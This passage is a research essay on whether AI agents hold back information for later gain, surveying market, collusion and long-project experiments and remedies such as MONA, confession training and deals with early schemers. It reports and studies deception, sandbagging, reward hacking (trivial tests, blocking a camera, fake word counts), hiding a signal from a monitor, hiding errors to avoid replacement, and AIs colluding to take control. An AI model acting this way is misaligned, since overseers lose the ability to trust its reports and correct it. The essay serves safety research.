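In the inequality from the first section, an agent gains by holding back when p × c × V > D + S. If the later report falls outside the episode and the agent cares only about the episode, V is 0, so the agent gains nothing by saving the fault, however likely it is to be in place next week. It reports the fault now if doing so has any value to it. It may still say nothing if reporting would lower its reward this week, but it would then be avoiding an immediate loss.

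The same reasoning applies to hiding ability. *Scheming AIs* gives the example of asking a model to break into a computer and make a blue banana appear on its screen. The developers may not know how to do this, but they can easily see whether the banana appears and give the highest reward if it does. A model whose only goal is that reward has no reason to fail on purpose, but one with a longer-term goal might do so to make the developers underestimate its ability.

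An agent with no stake in later episodes may disclose what other agents are hiding. Suppose several AIs plan to seize control in six months, and the agent's episode lasts a week. The agent gains nothing from their plan, so it would reveal the plan if that earned it more reward this week. Redwood Research makes a similar argument about using one copy of a model to monitor another. If the monitor earns reward for catching bad behavior, it has no reason to protect the other copy, as long as its own evaluators can recognize the behavior it reports.

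This would not hold for a model whose goal is to remain in use, even if that means less reward. If it were monitoring another copy of itself, it might reason that exposing the copy would lead the company to withdraw them both.

An agent that cares only about the current episode can still care about more than the near future, since it may treat its whole deployment as one episode. It may also expect someone to change its reward later. Redwood Research raises the speculative possibility that an agent will help other AIs gain power because it expects them to reward it afterwards. If the agent counts that later reward as part of its current reward, V is no longer 0.

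## What experiments with AI agents have found

To show that an agent withholds information for later use, an experiment has to establish that the agent had the information and didn't reveal it, that it could gain from the information later, and that it withheld more or less when the experimenter changed the horizon, meaning how much of the future counted. Many studies find AI agents hiding things, but few give the agent a way to gain from it later, and fewer still vary the horizon.

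### A market with three, six or nine rounds

The economist Spyros Galanis varied the time horizon in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*. In each market, three AI traders start with £1,000 each and bet on whether a company's quarterly profits will exceed a million. In three of the four versions, each trader also receives one private signal, such as whether sales in a particular country will exceed a million. Each signal is equally likely to be Yes or No, and the three signals together determine the answer.

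The traders take turns in a fixed order, with one trader acting per round. A market lasts 3, 6 or 9 rounds, so each trader gets one, two or three turns. Each trader's instructions state the number of rounds. With every trade, the trader writes a private note that it can read on later turns. In half of the markets, it also posts a public comment.

A share in Yes pays £1 if the answer is Yes and nothing otherwise. An automatic market maker sets the price. A trader that moves the price of Yes from p to p′ gains

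100 × ln(p′/p) pounds if the answer is Yes, and
100 × ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) pounds if the answer is No.

Traders therefore earn money by moving the price towards the truth before anyone else does, which can make it worthwhile to hide a signal.

Suppose the answer is Yes only if all three signals are Yes, the price starts at 0.50, and trader 1 has a Yes signal. Given that signal, the answer has a 25% chance of being Yes. If trader 1 maximizes only its gain from this round, it pushes the price down to 0.25, for an expected gain of about £13. But this trade reveals its signal, because with a No signal it would have pushed the price to 0. The other two traders can then work out the answer by the end of round 3, leaving nothing to earn in round 4.

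Trader 1 could instead make no trade and say nothing. If the other two signals are also Yes, trader 2 moves the price to 0.25 and trader 3 moves it back to 0.50, but neither can go further without knowing trader 1's signal. In round 4, trader 1 pushes the price to almost 1 and gains £69. This has a one in four chance of happening, so waiting is worth about £17. In a three-round market, trader 1 has no second turn and should trade at once.

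The plan fails if the others draw conclusions from trader 1's silence. A trader with a No would have traded immediately, so a thoughtful trader 2 would guess that trader 1 has a Yes.

### When the traders revealed their signals

Galanis ran 3,500 of these markets in January 2026, using eight models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open ones. The traders' private notes averaged 83.5 words and their public comments averaged 40. The private note was longer 94% of the time. This is weak evidence of withholding, because the traders had to justify a trade in the private note, which naturally takes more words than a public remark.

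A better measure is whether each public comment revealed, avoided or misstated the trader's signal, as judged by a model. The table uses Galanis's estimates to show how far the odds of avoiding or misstating the signal fell below their round 1 level. "Last" marks a trader's final turn.

| Round | Trader | 3-round markets | 6-round markets | 9-round markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 35% lower (last) | 31% lower | 32% lower |
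| 3 | 3 | 47% lower (last) | 50% lower | 48% lower |
| 4 | 1 | | 24% lower (last) | 11% lower |
| 5 | 2 | | 13% lower (last) | 15% lower |
| 6 | 3 | | 40% lower (last) | 46% lower |
| 7 | 1 | | | 17% lower (last) |
| 8 | 2 | | | 6% lower (last) |
| 9 | 3 | | | 38% lower (last) |

Disclosure rose in rounds 3, 6 and 9, but trader 3 does not appear to have been saving its signal until the game was nearly over. In rounds 3 and 6, it revealed about as much when it had another turn left as when it didn't. If it had been saving its signal, it would have revealed less in those rounds in the longer markets.

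Traders 1 and 2 were not reliably more open on their own last turns either. Trader 1 was somewhat more open in round 4 when that was its last turn, but the difference could be due to chance. In nine-round markets, neither trader's comments on its last turn differed reliably from its comments in round 1.

Galanis suggests that the agents were reacting to the numbers 3, 6 and 9 themselves, because these are the possible lengths of a market. However, trader 3 always trades in those rounds, so the experiment can't distinguish a response to the number from a habit of whoever trades third. Under either explanation, the agents did not account for how many turns they had left.

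The results for traders 1 and 2 are weaker evidence than those for trader 3. After its last trade, a trader neither gains nor loses by revealing its signal, so even a perfect planner might not reveal it. In round 6 of a nine-round market, trader 3 could still have lost something by revealing its signal, although its trade in round 3 may already have given the signal away.

### Telling agents to plan ahead

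Traders in half of the markets had instructions to maximize their expected payoff in the current round and ignore the rest. Those in the other half had instructions to maximize their total payoff over all rounds and to consider how a trade would affect other traders' beliefs. The odds of concealment differed by only about 1% between the two groups, though the data would also fit a difference of up to about 15%. The gap between private notes and public comments also differed by only a word or two.

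Other information in the prompt had a much larger effect. In about half of the 3,500 markets, traders first read a summary of the earlier results, including the finding that public comments had no effect on the market's accuracy. Their odds of hiding or misstating the signal were 2.4 times those of the other traders, and the gap between notes and comments was about 15 words larger. The model versions were the same, but these markets ran after the others, so the comparison is weaker than one based on random assignment. The comparison suggests that the agents could change how much they revealed but didn't base this on the horizon.

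The experiment gives little evidence on whether traders profited from hiding a signal. Average profits were about the same with and without public comments, but the traders' total profit depends only on the starting price, the final price and the answer. A trader who stayed silent could therefore have gained at another's expense without changing the average.

In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the second-easiest version, all 144 markets ended close to the right answer, compared with 69% in the first January wave. In the hardest version, the newer models' markets ended close to the right answer no more often than the earlier models' did. The analysis of timing covers only the January models, so it leaves open whether stronger models might plan their disclosures better.

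All the markets had a known last round. Galanis considered ending them at random but decided against it, partly because the prompt was already long. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether agents disclose earlier when they don't know which round will be their last.

### Trading less on a secret

An agent can also withhold information by acting on it less. In Kyle's market, described earlier, a trader that places smaller orders keeps more of its information private. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-powered trading, algorithmic collusion, and price efficiency*, simulated informed traders that learn by trial and error, and found that the traders came to collude, which made prices less efficient. According to the researchers, when there is little random trading to hide their orders, the traders deter one another from trading harder by threatening to retaliate; when there is more, a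 bias in how they learn keeps their orders small.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested whether such traders retaliate. In their main version, two traders in Kyle's market both know the asset's value, and each one's orders move the price against both. If they compete, each orders more than is best for them jointly. A cartel would order less and share the profit a single trader could earn.

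The asset gets a new, unrelated value each period, so neither trader can use its private information in a later period. Holding back can bring a later gain only if it influences the rival, for instance by avoiding retaliation.

Tran and Yu measure restraint on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the cartel level. They first tested traders that use Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of how profitable each order is. Some were forward-looking, with a discount factor of 0.95, and others were myopic. The last column of the table follows from the size of the orders relative to the random trading.

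| | Restraint | Order per unit of value, each trader | Share of the traders' information that reaches the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 0 | 0.71 | 67% |
| Forward-looking learners | 0.86 | 0.53 | 53% |
| Cartel | 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Myopic learners | 1.24 | 0.45 | 45% |

The forward-looking learners came close to the cartel level, but the myopic learners, which gave no weight to later profits, held back even more. The forward-looking learners' result therefore doesn't show that they held back for the sake of later profits.

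Tran and Yu also tested for retaliation directly. They copied a running market and forced one trader in the copy to place a more profitable order for one period. The rival behaved no differently than in the original market, and the deviating trader gained about 23% of a period's competitive profit. The learners' restraint therefore cost them money, and no threat of retaliation sustained it.

### How a learner can become too cautious

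The learning bias can arise even when a trader has no rival. Suppose a small order always earns 1, while a large one earns 5 or loses 2 with equal probability. The large order earns more on average, at 1.5. But if a learner tries it once and loses 2, its estimate of what the large order earns can fall below its estimate for the small one. It then keeps choosing the small order and rarely tries the large one enough to correct the estimate.

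Random trading has the same effect in the simulated market, because it makes some good large orders look bad. Tran and Yu confirmed this by also updating the learner's estimates for orders it had not placed, which reduced restraint from 0.86 to −0.10. The negative value means that trading was slightly more aggressive than under competition. A learner trading alone also placed orders that were too small, and the shortfall was largest when it was myopic.

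With much less random trading, the forward-looking learners showed some sign of strategy. When one traded harder, its rival also traded harder in the next period, while myopic learners did not respond this way. This difference fits the view that later profits matter when traders can see each other's behavior more clearly. But the response was too weak to deter a learner from trading harder, because doing so still brought a small gain.

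### Language models that learned a fixed rule

Tran and Yu also trained small language models by having them trade against copies of themselves for 16 periods at a time. In some runs, training counted later rewards with a discount factor of 0.9, and in others only the current reward counted. In a market with twice as much random trading as in the table, a model with 0.6 billion parameters learned under both conditions to order an amount equal to the asset value given in its prompt, such as 0.60 for an asset worth 0.60.

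In this market, the model ordered 1.00 per unit of value, close to the 1.06 a cartel would order and well below the 1.41 expected under competition. It earned 15% more than the competitive profit. This looks like collusion, but the model ordered the same amount when it had no rival, and neither copy of the model reacted when the other traded harder.

In another run, with half as much random trading, the model again learned to place an order equal to the asset's value. The competitive order was only 0.71, so the same rule made the model look far too aggressive. An observer who saw only one of these markets could have concluded that the model was carefully protecting its information or recklessly giving it away, depending on which one they saw.

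Once the model had settled on the rule, it had little chance of learning another. Training strengthens attempts that do better than average, and no attempt does better if they all place the same order.

Models that had received no special training didn't retaliate either. In 140 tests on language-model traders, trained and untrained, that had no instructions to punish, two showed a significant response, and chance alone would produce about three. The test can detect retaliation, though. When Tran and Yu told two models to punish a rival that traded too hard, both showed a clear response, but only when they could see the rival's orders.

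### When later rewards did change behavior

Counting later rewards made a difference when Tran and Yu trained a language model against a scripted rival that actually punished it. The rival normally traded at the cartel level, but if the model's order was too large, the rival placed orders at twice the competitive level for the next three periods.

In three runs that counted later rewards, the model learned to avoid punishment, triggering it in about 1% of periods or fewer by the end of training. In three runs that counted only current rewards, it was still punished in 4% to 11% of periods. When Tran and Yu then paired each kind of model with a copy of itself, restraint was 0.95 for the model trained to count later rewards and 0.58 for the one trained to count only current rewards.

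In this experiment, the training horizon changed how much an agent used its private information. The prompt told both kinds of model to maximize total profit over all periods, so the difference came from which rewards training counted. But the forward-looking model held back to avoid punishment, and it gained nothing from the withholding itself. It also kept trading cautiously against a copy of itself, even though the copy never punished it.

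A pricing game gave a similar result. The rival copied the model's price from the previous period, so a price cut won customers for only one period. A model trained on both current and later rewards learned to charge the monopoly price, while one trained only on current rewards cut its price to about the competitive level.

An agent may not learn a behavior that brings later rewards if it rarely tries that behavior. In another version of the pricing game, the rival undercut the model in about half of all periods. The model could stop the undercutting for ten periods by answering with a costly price war. Early in a run, this would earn about one period's competitive profit more than matching the rival's price. The model never learned to do this in nine training runs, and in each run it tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities.

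Tran and Yu then replaced one in ten of the model's answers with the choice to start a price war, and trained the model as if it had made that choice itself. It learned to start price wars in all four runs. Whether a model learns to withhold information could also depend on chance, since training can't reinforce withholding if the model never tries it.

### Information passed down a chain

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* also covers agents that are supposed to cooperate, unlike the openly competing agents in the market experiments. In its relay, one agent has information that later agents can get only from its report. That agent can raise its own payoff by leaving out, distorting or inventing details. The later agents then act on the report, and the group appears to be working well.

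In this arrangement, the agent gains after the omission, from what the others do next. But it doesn't need to save the information, and may have no further use for it once the others have acted on the report. The coding agent, by contrast, gains from the payments fault only by revealing it later.

Huang and colleagues repeat each simulation several times and change one feature of the interaction at a time, such as who can communicate with whom or how the agents are rewarded. Changing the rewards can show whether an agent misreports because doing so increases its reward. To find out whether it is saving information for later, the researchers would also have to change whether it gets another turn.

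They find that warnings in the agents' instructions are often not enough to prevent the group of risks that includes the relay. Agents may keep exploiting the rules as long as they benefit and nothing in the environment stops them.

### Omissions during a long project

*LH-DECEPTION* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a project closer to the coding agent's. One model works as a consultant to a start-up and completes 14 linked tasks, from estimating the size of the market to writing the final launch plan. A second model supervises it, gives feedback and can ask for up to three attempts at each task. Unexpected events put the consultant under pressure, such as survey data going missing or investors threatening to withdraw $500,000 unless they receive a report within two weeks. Afterwards, a third model reads the whole record and marks any deception.

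Xu and colleagues tested 11 models 20 times each. The auditor marked between 21% (Claude Sonnet 4) and 79% (an early-2025 version of DeepSeek V3) of interactions as deceptive. Most of the deception was making things up. Concealment and evasive answers were less common, although their share grew when an event left the consultant without important facts. The overall rates therefore mainly reflect false statements and are much weaker evidence of withholding.

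The simulation is long enough for an early omission to matter later. To see whether this happened, Xu and colleagues compared two ways of auditing the same records. The auditor saw either only the step immediately after each unexpected event or the whole history up to that point. It found 7.1% more deception when it saw the whole history. Up to 12.6% of the additional cases were subtle omissions or misstatements that came several turns after the event.

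These delayed cases were rare. For every 1,000 instances the auditor found with the short view, it would find about 71 more with the long view, and at most about 9 of those would be delayed omissions or misstatements. The comparison varied only what the auditor could see. The consultant had the same 14 tasks ahead of it in both cases, so the result can't show whether it would have been more open in a shorter project.

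There is also little sign that deception helped the consultant, which was supposed to satisfy the supervisor. The models that deceived most tended to earn the lowest scores for trust and satisfaction. This is a comparison between models, and weaker models may have done worse work and made up more to cover for it. Still, an agent that was skillfully withholding information for later gain should have scored better.

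### What the designs cannot separate

An agent's silence may not change with the horizon because the agent can't plan ahead, because it can plan but sees nothing to gain from silence, or because earlier training gave it a habit of openness. Any of these could be true of Galanis's traders. The hidden signal had some potential value in the longer markets, but nobody knows how much value the traders thought it had, or whether they considered its later value at all.

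An agent can also conceal something with no later use in mind. A model that objects to a task might deliberately do it badly without telling anyone. This hides its ability, but the model may achieve its aim as soon as the work goes badly. To test for a later gain, researchers could tell the model in some trials that its results would affect its future assignments and in others that nobody would use them again. If it did equally badly in both, it would probably be objecting to the work itself.

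Researchers have also changed the horizon in two ways. Galanis changed the instructions and the number of rounds for models that had already finished training, while Tran and Yu kept the instructions the same and changed which rewards counted during training. A model might ignore an instruction to plan ahead because its earlier training rewarded it for answering one question at a time, yet learn to plan if training rewarded it over many rounds. Experiments on already trained models can't rule this out. Those that change the training rewards have so far used mostly very small models, which may not be able to form plans that a larger one could.

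An agent's notes are inconclusive evidence of what it was planning. In the pricing game, GPT-5.2 wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, and it responded when a rival cut its price. Several smaller models wrote about the same things in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated. A private note such as "save this for later" would be a reason to look more closely, but the agent might not act on it. The small trading models learned their rule without writing down a reason, and an agent could learn to stay silent in the same way.

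The experiments also differ in what the later gain depends on. In Tran and Yu's market, the secret expires after one period, so an agent can benefit later only through its rival's reaction. In Galanis's market, the secret lasts, but every trade may reveal part of it. In the coding case, the fault stays in the code until someone repairs it, and the agent can continue its other work without revealing it. Evidence that agents fail to save a trading signal is therefore only indirect evidence about whether they would save a fault.

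## Ways to make early disclosure the better choice

Under the inequality in the first section, the coding agent saves the payments fault for later when p × c × V is greater than D + S. Penalties for late disclosure raise S, the expected loss from staying silent. A company can also keep the later gain V out of training, reward the agent separately for admitting what it left out, wait before using a report to change the agent's terms, or commit to those terms in advance.

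### Rewarding each step on its own

If training credits each step only with its own reward, the agent gains nothing by saving the fault. But it also gains nothing from useful work that pays off later, such as writing a good set of tests. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way around this. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each step alone but adds an overseer's forecast of how much the step will help later. In place of the return for step t, MONA uses

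r_t + a_t,

where r_t is the step's own reward and a_t is the overseer's approval. The overseer decides on a_t without seeing what the action leads to.

Suppose again that reporting the fault earns 1 in week two and saving it earns 3 in final testing. Under MONA, the 3 no longer counts towards the choice in week two. If the supervisor gives an approval of 2 for reporting a serious fault and 0.5 for a routine report, reporting the fault is worth 1 + 2 = 3, while staying silent and filing a routine report is worth 0.5. The supervisor only has to recognize that news of a fault is useful, and doesn't need to suspect the agent of hiding anything.

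Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three test environments. In one, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) writes test cases for a programming problem and then writes code that has to pass them. The reward for the test cases depends on whether they are correct, but not on how much they cover. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial test cases, such as a set that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on better, unseen tests. The model trained with MONA had exactly the same reward function for each step, and it earned a lower measured reward but solved the problems better.

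A loan-review task comes closer to withholding information for later use. The model first rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then uses only the rewritten text to decide whether to lend. In the data, nationality always predicts the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at the nationality in the rewritten text without mentioning it. In one example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for any discussion of nationality found almost none. The MONA model made roughly the best decisions possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality on the application didn't affect its decisions.

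The last environment is a grid in which an agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the task once it detects a box going in. Agents trained to count rewards from enough later steps learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as the researchers intended.

These tests are small. The language-model tasks have only two steps, and no agent in any of the three tests withholds a discovery to reveal later. The tests show that removing later rewards from training can prevent plans that need several steps, which is only indirect evidence that it would keep an agent from saving a fault for later.

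### When the overseer lacks foresight

An agent trained with MONA learns only the long-term plans whose value its overseer recognizes. Suppose the coding agent can spend a week either writing routine code for a reward of 1 or building a test that reproduces the payments fault. The test earns no reward that week but would save the company trouble later. A supervisor who recognizes this benefit might give the test an approval of 4, but if the supervisor misses it and gives 0, the agent learns to write routine code.

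Farquhar and colleagues cite "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved of the move in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. When the researchers added random errors to the approval in the box-pushing task, the agent trained one step at a time did the task less reliably. Counting some later steps restored its performance, but counting too many brought back the camera trick.

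An overseer might try to improve these forecasts by looking at what happens after each action, but this can undo the benefit of MONA. In the loan task, the researchers replaced the forecast with the result of having a second, fixed model decide from the rewritten application. The agent learned to signal the applicant's nationality to that model through the tone of its summary. The coding agent's company could make a similar mistake if it noticed that projects with uneventful early reports earned more credit in final testing, and approved of them for that reason. It would again be rewarding the agent for saving faults for later.

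MONA also leaves the agent some reasons to stay silent. The agent can still learn to leave out anything that would lower this week's approval, such as its own mistakes. It may also have a goal from other training that gives it a reason to wait. The steps have to be short. If one step covers the whole project, the agent can withhold the fault for later use within that step. For the systems of 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended more monitoring before trying MONA.

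### Paying for a confession

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward a model for disclosure. After answering, the model receives a request for a confession, which lists the instructions the answer should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts or difficult judgments. A separate model scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps whatever it gained by cheating and earns a second reward for admitting it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in.

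OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so if it broke its instructions half the time, it left 8.8% of its violations unconfessed. Most of the failures to confess happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

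Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is usually the easier way for a model to earn the confession reward, even when it has cheated on the task. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem and a 50% chance of fooling the scorer. Training teaches it to fool the scorer. But when it confesses, it can point to exactly what it did, so an honest admission might convince the scorer 90% of the time. If a false denial still works only 50% of the time, training favors the admission.

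An experiment with a deliberately weak scorer supports this argument. The task was to write sentences of particular lengths, and the scorer was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool it by writing "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. The same scorer also judged the model's confessions, but they became more accurate during training. By the end, the model confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had broken the rule.

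### Whether confessions would reveal a saved fault

The word-count trick is easy to check once the model points it out, but a false claim that nothing is wrong can be much harder to check. *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* objects that if the AI writes "this is fine", verifying that is as hard as verifying the original work. Suppose the scorer accepts an honest admission with probability h and a false denial with probability f. Training favors honesty only if h is greater than f. If the scorer cannot find the payments fault itself, f might be 95% and h 90%, and the agent would learn to deny knowing about the fault. The paper accepts that honesty is probably easier for today's models, but expects this to change as AIs get better at predicting which false statements will succeed.

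A model with a goal that reaches beyond the episode has another reason to deny using a trick, because the developers may fix the weakness the trick exploits. Suppose an admission earns 1 more than a denial, and the trick would earn 0.2 in each of the next 20 episodes. If an admission leads the developers to fix the weakness, the model gains 1 and loses 4. One reply, as noted earlier, is that the model misses the confession reward each time it denies the trick, so training makes denials less common.

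The reply is convincing only if the scorer usually catches denials. If f is nearly as high as h, a denial barely lowers the score, so training does little to discourage it. The reply also fails if the model protects its goal by confessing throughout training and then stops confessing after deployment.

A follow-up analysis by Barak and colleagues found that confession training made models more likely to admit bad behavior on most tests. But confessions seemed to get worse on a sandbagging test in which the developers would not deploy the model if it scored above 50%. In most of the failures, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not explain that it was trying to stay below the threshold. A developer who read such a confession would know that the score was unreliable, but not that the model was hiding its ability in order to influence the deployment decision.

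Barak and colleagues also note that a model might answer honestly when asked about a problem but never mention one that nobody thought to ask about. A company that wants to hear about faults its model is holding back should therefore explicitly instruct the model to report faults promptly, so that holding one back counts as a violation. It should also ask for confessions every week, because even an honest confession comes too late if the company asks for it only at the end of the project.

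### Waiting before using a report

An agent may also misreport because an honest report would worsen its later terms, as in the ratchet effect. *Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) studies a designer who deals repeatedly with such an agent. In each round, the agent learns something private and makes a report, which may be false. The designer uses the reports to work out what the agent wants and to improve the terms it offers. To discourage false reports, the designer keeps each report from affecting the terms for the next ℓ rounds.

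A false report in round t can then benefit the agent in round t + ℓ + 1 at the earliest. If at most 1 is at stake in each round, the later gain is at most

γ^(ℓ+1) + γ^(ℓ+2) + … = γ^(ℓ+1) / (1 − γ).

Wu and colleagues use a slightly looser limit, γ^ℓ / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and a delay of ℓ = 50 rounds, the limit is about 0.05. An agent doesn't gain overall from a false report that reduces its payoff in the current round by more than that.

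| Delay in rounds | Largest later gain if γ = 0.9 | Largest later gain if γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 90 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 61 |
| 750 | Almost 0 | 0.05 |

Delaying the later gain makes it worth less to the agent only if the agent discounts future rewards (γ < 1). Developers usually train language models with γ = 1, but a delay can still help if it is long enough to push the gain past the end of the episode.

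In the example from the section on hiding ability, the factory manager hid spare capacity for a quarter, losing 2 immediately and gaining 5 in the next quarter. If the planner waits an extra ℓ quarters before raising the target, that gain is worth 5δ^(ℓ+1) today. With δ at 0.9, this falls below 2 once ℓ reaches 8, so the manager shows the factory's full capacity from the start.

In exchange, the planner keeps the old terms for eight more quarters. It earns 10 from the factory in each of those quarters, although it already knows enough to demand terms that would earn it 15. But 10 is still more than the 7 it earns from a factory that hides its capacity.

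The delay also slows down a designer who is still learning. In the main stage of their method, Wu and colleagues divide the rounds into blocks of ℓ + 1, where ℓ is the delay. The designer sets new terms at the start of each block, repeats them until it ends, and learns only from the first round. With a delay of 50, a thousand rounds allow about 20 changes, and a bad choice of terms lasts for 51 rounds. At other points, the designer offers dummy terms that ignore the agent's report. Even so, the designer's average loss per round, compared with the best terms for a myopic agent, shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

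Some information is too urgent for a delayed response. A developer who learns that a model can break into computers can't wait 50 rounds before restricting it. With the payments fault, the company could repair the code immediately and wait before changing the agent's workload or permissions. But this wouldn't stop the agent from saving the fault for final testing, because it gets more credit for a late report. In the model of Wu and colleagues, the agent's private information is new in every round, so the agent has nothing to save.

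### When a binding rule adds nothing

The company could also announce in advance how it will reward each kind of report, and bind itself to that rule. In *Evidence Games*, Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017) identify conditions under which this commitment leads to the same outcome as choosing the reward after seeing the evidence.

A 2015 version by Hart and colleagues illustrates this with a dean who wants to pay a professor as close as possible to what the professor is worth. Half of all professors have no evidence of their worth and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good evidence and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad evidence and are worth 30. Without a binding rule, professors with good evidence show it and get 90, as in Dye's model, and the dean pays all the others their average worth of 50.

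Professors would disclose bad evidence only if the dean promised at least as much for it as for silence. But silent professors with no evidence are worth 60, and professors with bad evidence only 30. Paying those with bad evidence more than the silent ones would move at least one of the two salaries further from what that group is worth. The dean therefore does best to pay both groups 50, as happens without a rule.

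The result assumes that every professor wants the highest possible salary, whatever the evidence shows. It also assumes that professors can hide evidence but not fake it, that they can always show all the evidence they have, and that they slightly prefer to show it when they lose nothing by it.

If the first assumption fails, a promise can help. Suppose half of all professors have no evidence and are worth 60, while the other half have bad evidence, are worth 30, and want a salary close to 50 because a higher one would bring unwelcome duties. The dean promises to pay 30 to professors who reveal bad evidence and 75 to those who stay silent. Professors with bad evidence then reveal it, because 30 is closer to 50 than 75 is. Without the promise, the dean would pay silent professors only 60, and those with bad evidence would stay silent because 60 is closer to 50 than 30 is.

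The payments fault also falls outside these conditions. The dean makes a single decision and only wants to set the right salary, whereas the company benefits from hearing about the fault early. In the first section's example, reporting immediately was worth 14 to the agent, counting what it would lose by staying silent, and waiting was worth 16.8. If the company raises the credit for an immediate report from 10 to 13, reporting immediately is worth 17 and the agent does so. The company could also cut the credit for a fault reported in final testing from 30 to 20, which would reduce the value of waiting to 11.2. It would then give out less credit, but agents would have less reason to look for faults late in a project.

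The higher credit works only if the agent trusts the company to pay it. Once the agent has reported the fault, the company has what it wanted and could save money by paying the old amount.

### How often to require reports

The company can also set dates on which the agent must report everything it knows. *Dynamic Information Acquisition and Optimal Disclosure Frequency* (Lee and Marinovic, 2023) examines how far apart such dates should be. In the model, a manager learns at a random time whether a firm is good or bad, and can pay to find out sooner. The manager announces good news immediately and hides bad news, so investors become more doubtful the longer they hear nothing.

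Suppose the supervisor is 85% sure that the agent's module is sound. The agent learns the truth at an average rate of 0.1 per week, or 0.35 if it runs extra tests. After five weeks of silence, the supervisor's confidence falls to 77% if they believe the agent isn't running extra tests, and to 50% if they believe it is. In the model, the manager pays for information only once confidence has fallen so far that proof of good news would be worth the cost.

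A compulsory report limits how long a manager can hide bad news. But shortly before the report is due, the manager stops paying for information because there is little left to gain from having it. Frequent reports can therefore leave investors knowing less. Lee and Marinovic find that reports should be less frequent if the regulator mainly wants managers to invest in the firm's quality, and more frequent if it mainly wants to prevent wasteful spending on information.

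If the coding agent has to state all known faults in a weekly report, leaving out the payments fault makes the report false, and a supervisor can check it against the agent's notes. But this rule doesn't make the agent look for faults. If finding faults in its own code counts against it, the agent may run fewer tests when it has to report every result. To prevent this, the company could also require particular tests each week.

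### Promises to AI systems

An earlier example described an agent that has made a serious error and faces a 40% chance of replacement if it admits this. With ten weeks left, admitting the error was worth 6.5 and hiding it 7.9. Suppose the company promises not to replace agents that admit their errors, and the agent believes with probability q that the company will keep its word. The chance of replacement is then 0.4 × (1 − q), so admitting the error is worth

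0.5 + 10 × [1 − 0.4(1 − q)].

This is more than 7.9 when q is above about 36%. With only four weeks left, q has to be above about 64%.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes promises of this kind to AIs that may be secretly pursuing goals of their own. A developer would reward such an AI for revealing that it is misaligned, ceasing to sandbag, or disclosing security weaknesses it knows about. The proposal is for AIs that have little chance of gaining lasting power and expect more capable systems to replace them soon, because these AIs lose little by cooperating.

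An AI is not a legal person and can't enforce a contract. Redwood Research therefore suggests paying a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

The AI takes a risk by negotiating at all, because once it has revealed its misalignment, the developer could use the information and refuse to pay. The AI would normally forget the conversation, while the developer would keep a record. Redwood Research considers the developer's lack of credibility the main obstacle. A larger offer can partly make up for it. If hiding is worth 2 to the AI and it thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer will pay, the offer has to be worth more than 20. But an implausibly large offer may make the AI more suspicious.

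Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that humans control much of what an AI remembers and perceives, so the AI has few independent ways to check a developer's offer. Developers have also taught models invented facts during training, and an AI that knows this has reason to doubt any document describing a generous offer. A developer that wants AIs to believe its offers later may therefore have to limit how often it deceives them now, even in tests.

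*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* agrees that credibility is a problem but considers it easier to solve than earlier proposals did. It gives similar weight to two other barriers: a deal may offer too little to one side, and the AI may be unable to make its own promises credible. A developer may also lack the authority to promise what the AI wants, for instance if that depends on a future government. These barriers need not prevent every deal, since a deal's strengths in one area can partly make up for weaknesses in another.

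The developer also has to decide what counts as disclosure. If it pays for any admission of misalignment, a harmless model could earn the money by making one up. If it pays only for proof, a misaligned model without convincing evidence gains nothing by speaking. A comment on *Making deals with early schemers* suggests paying something for an admission and more for compelling evidence. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that experts disagree about what such a deal would look like and whether to consider one at all.

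*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends starting with deals that both sides can complete and check soon, such as paying a model to stop sandbagging on tasks that are easy to score. The payments fault suits this approach because the agent can hand over a failing test, and the company can rerun it and give the agent its credit the same day.
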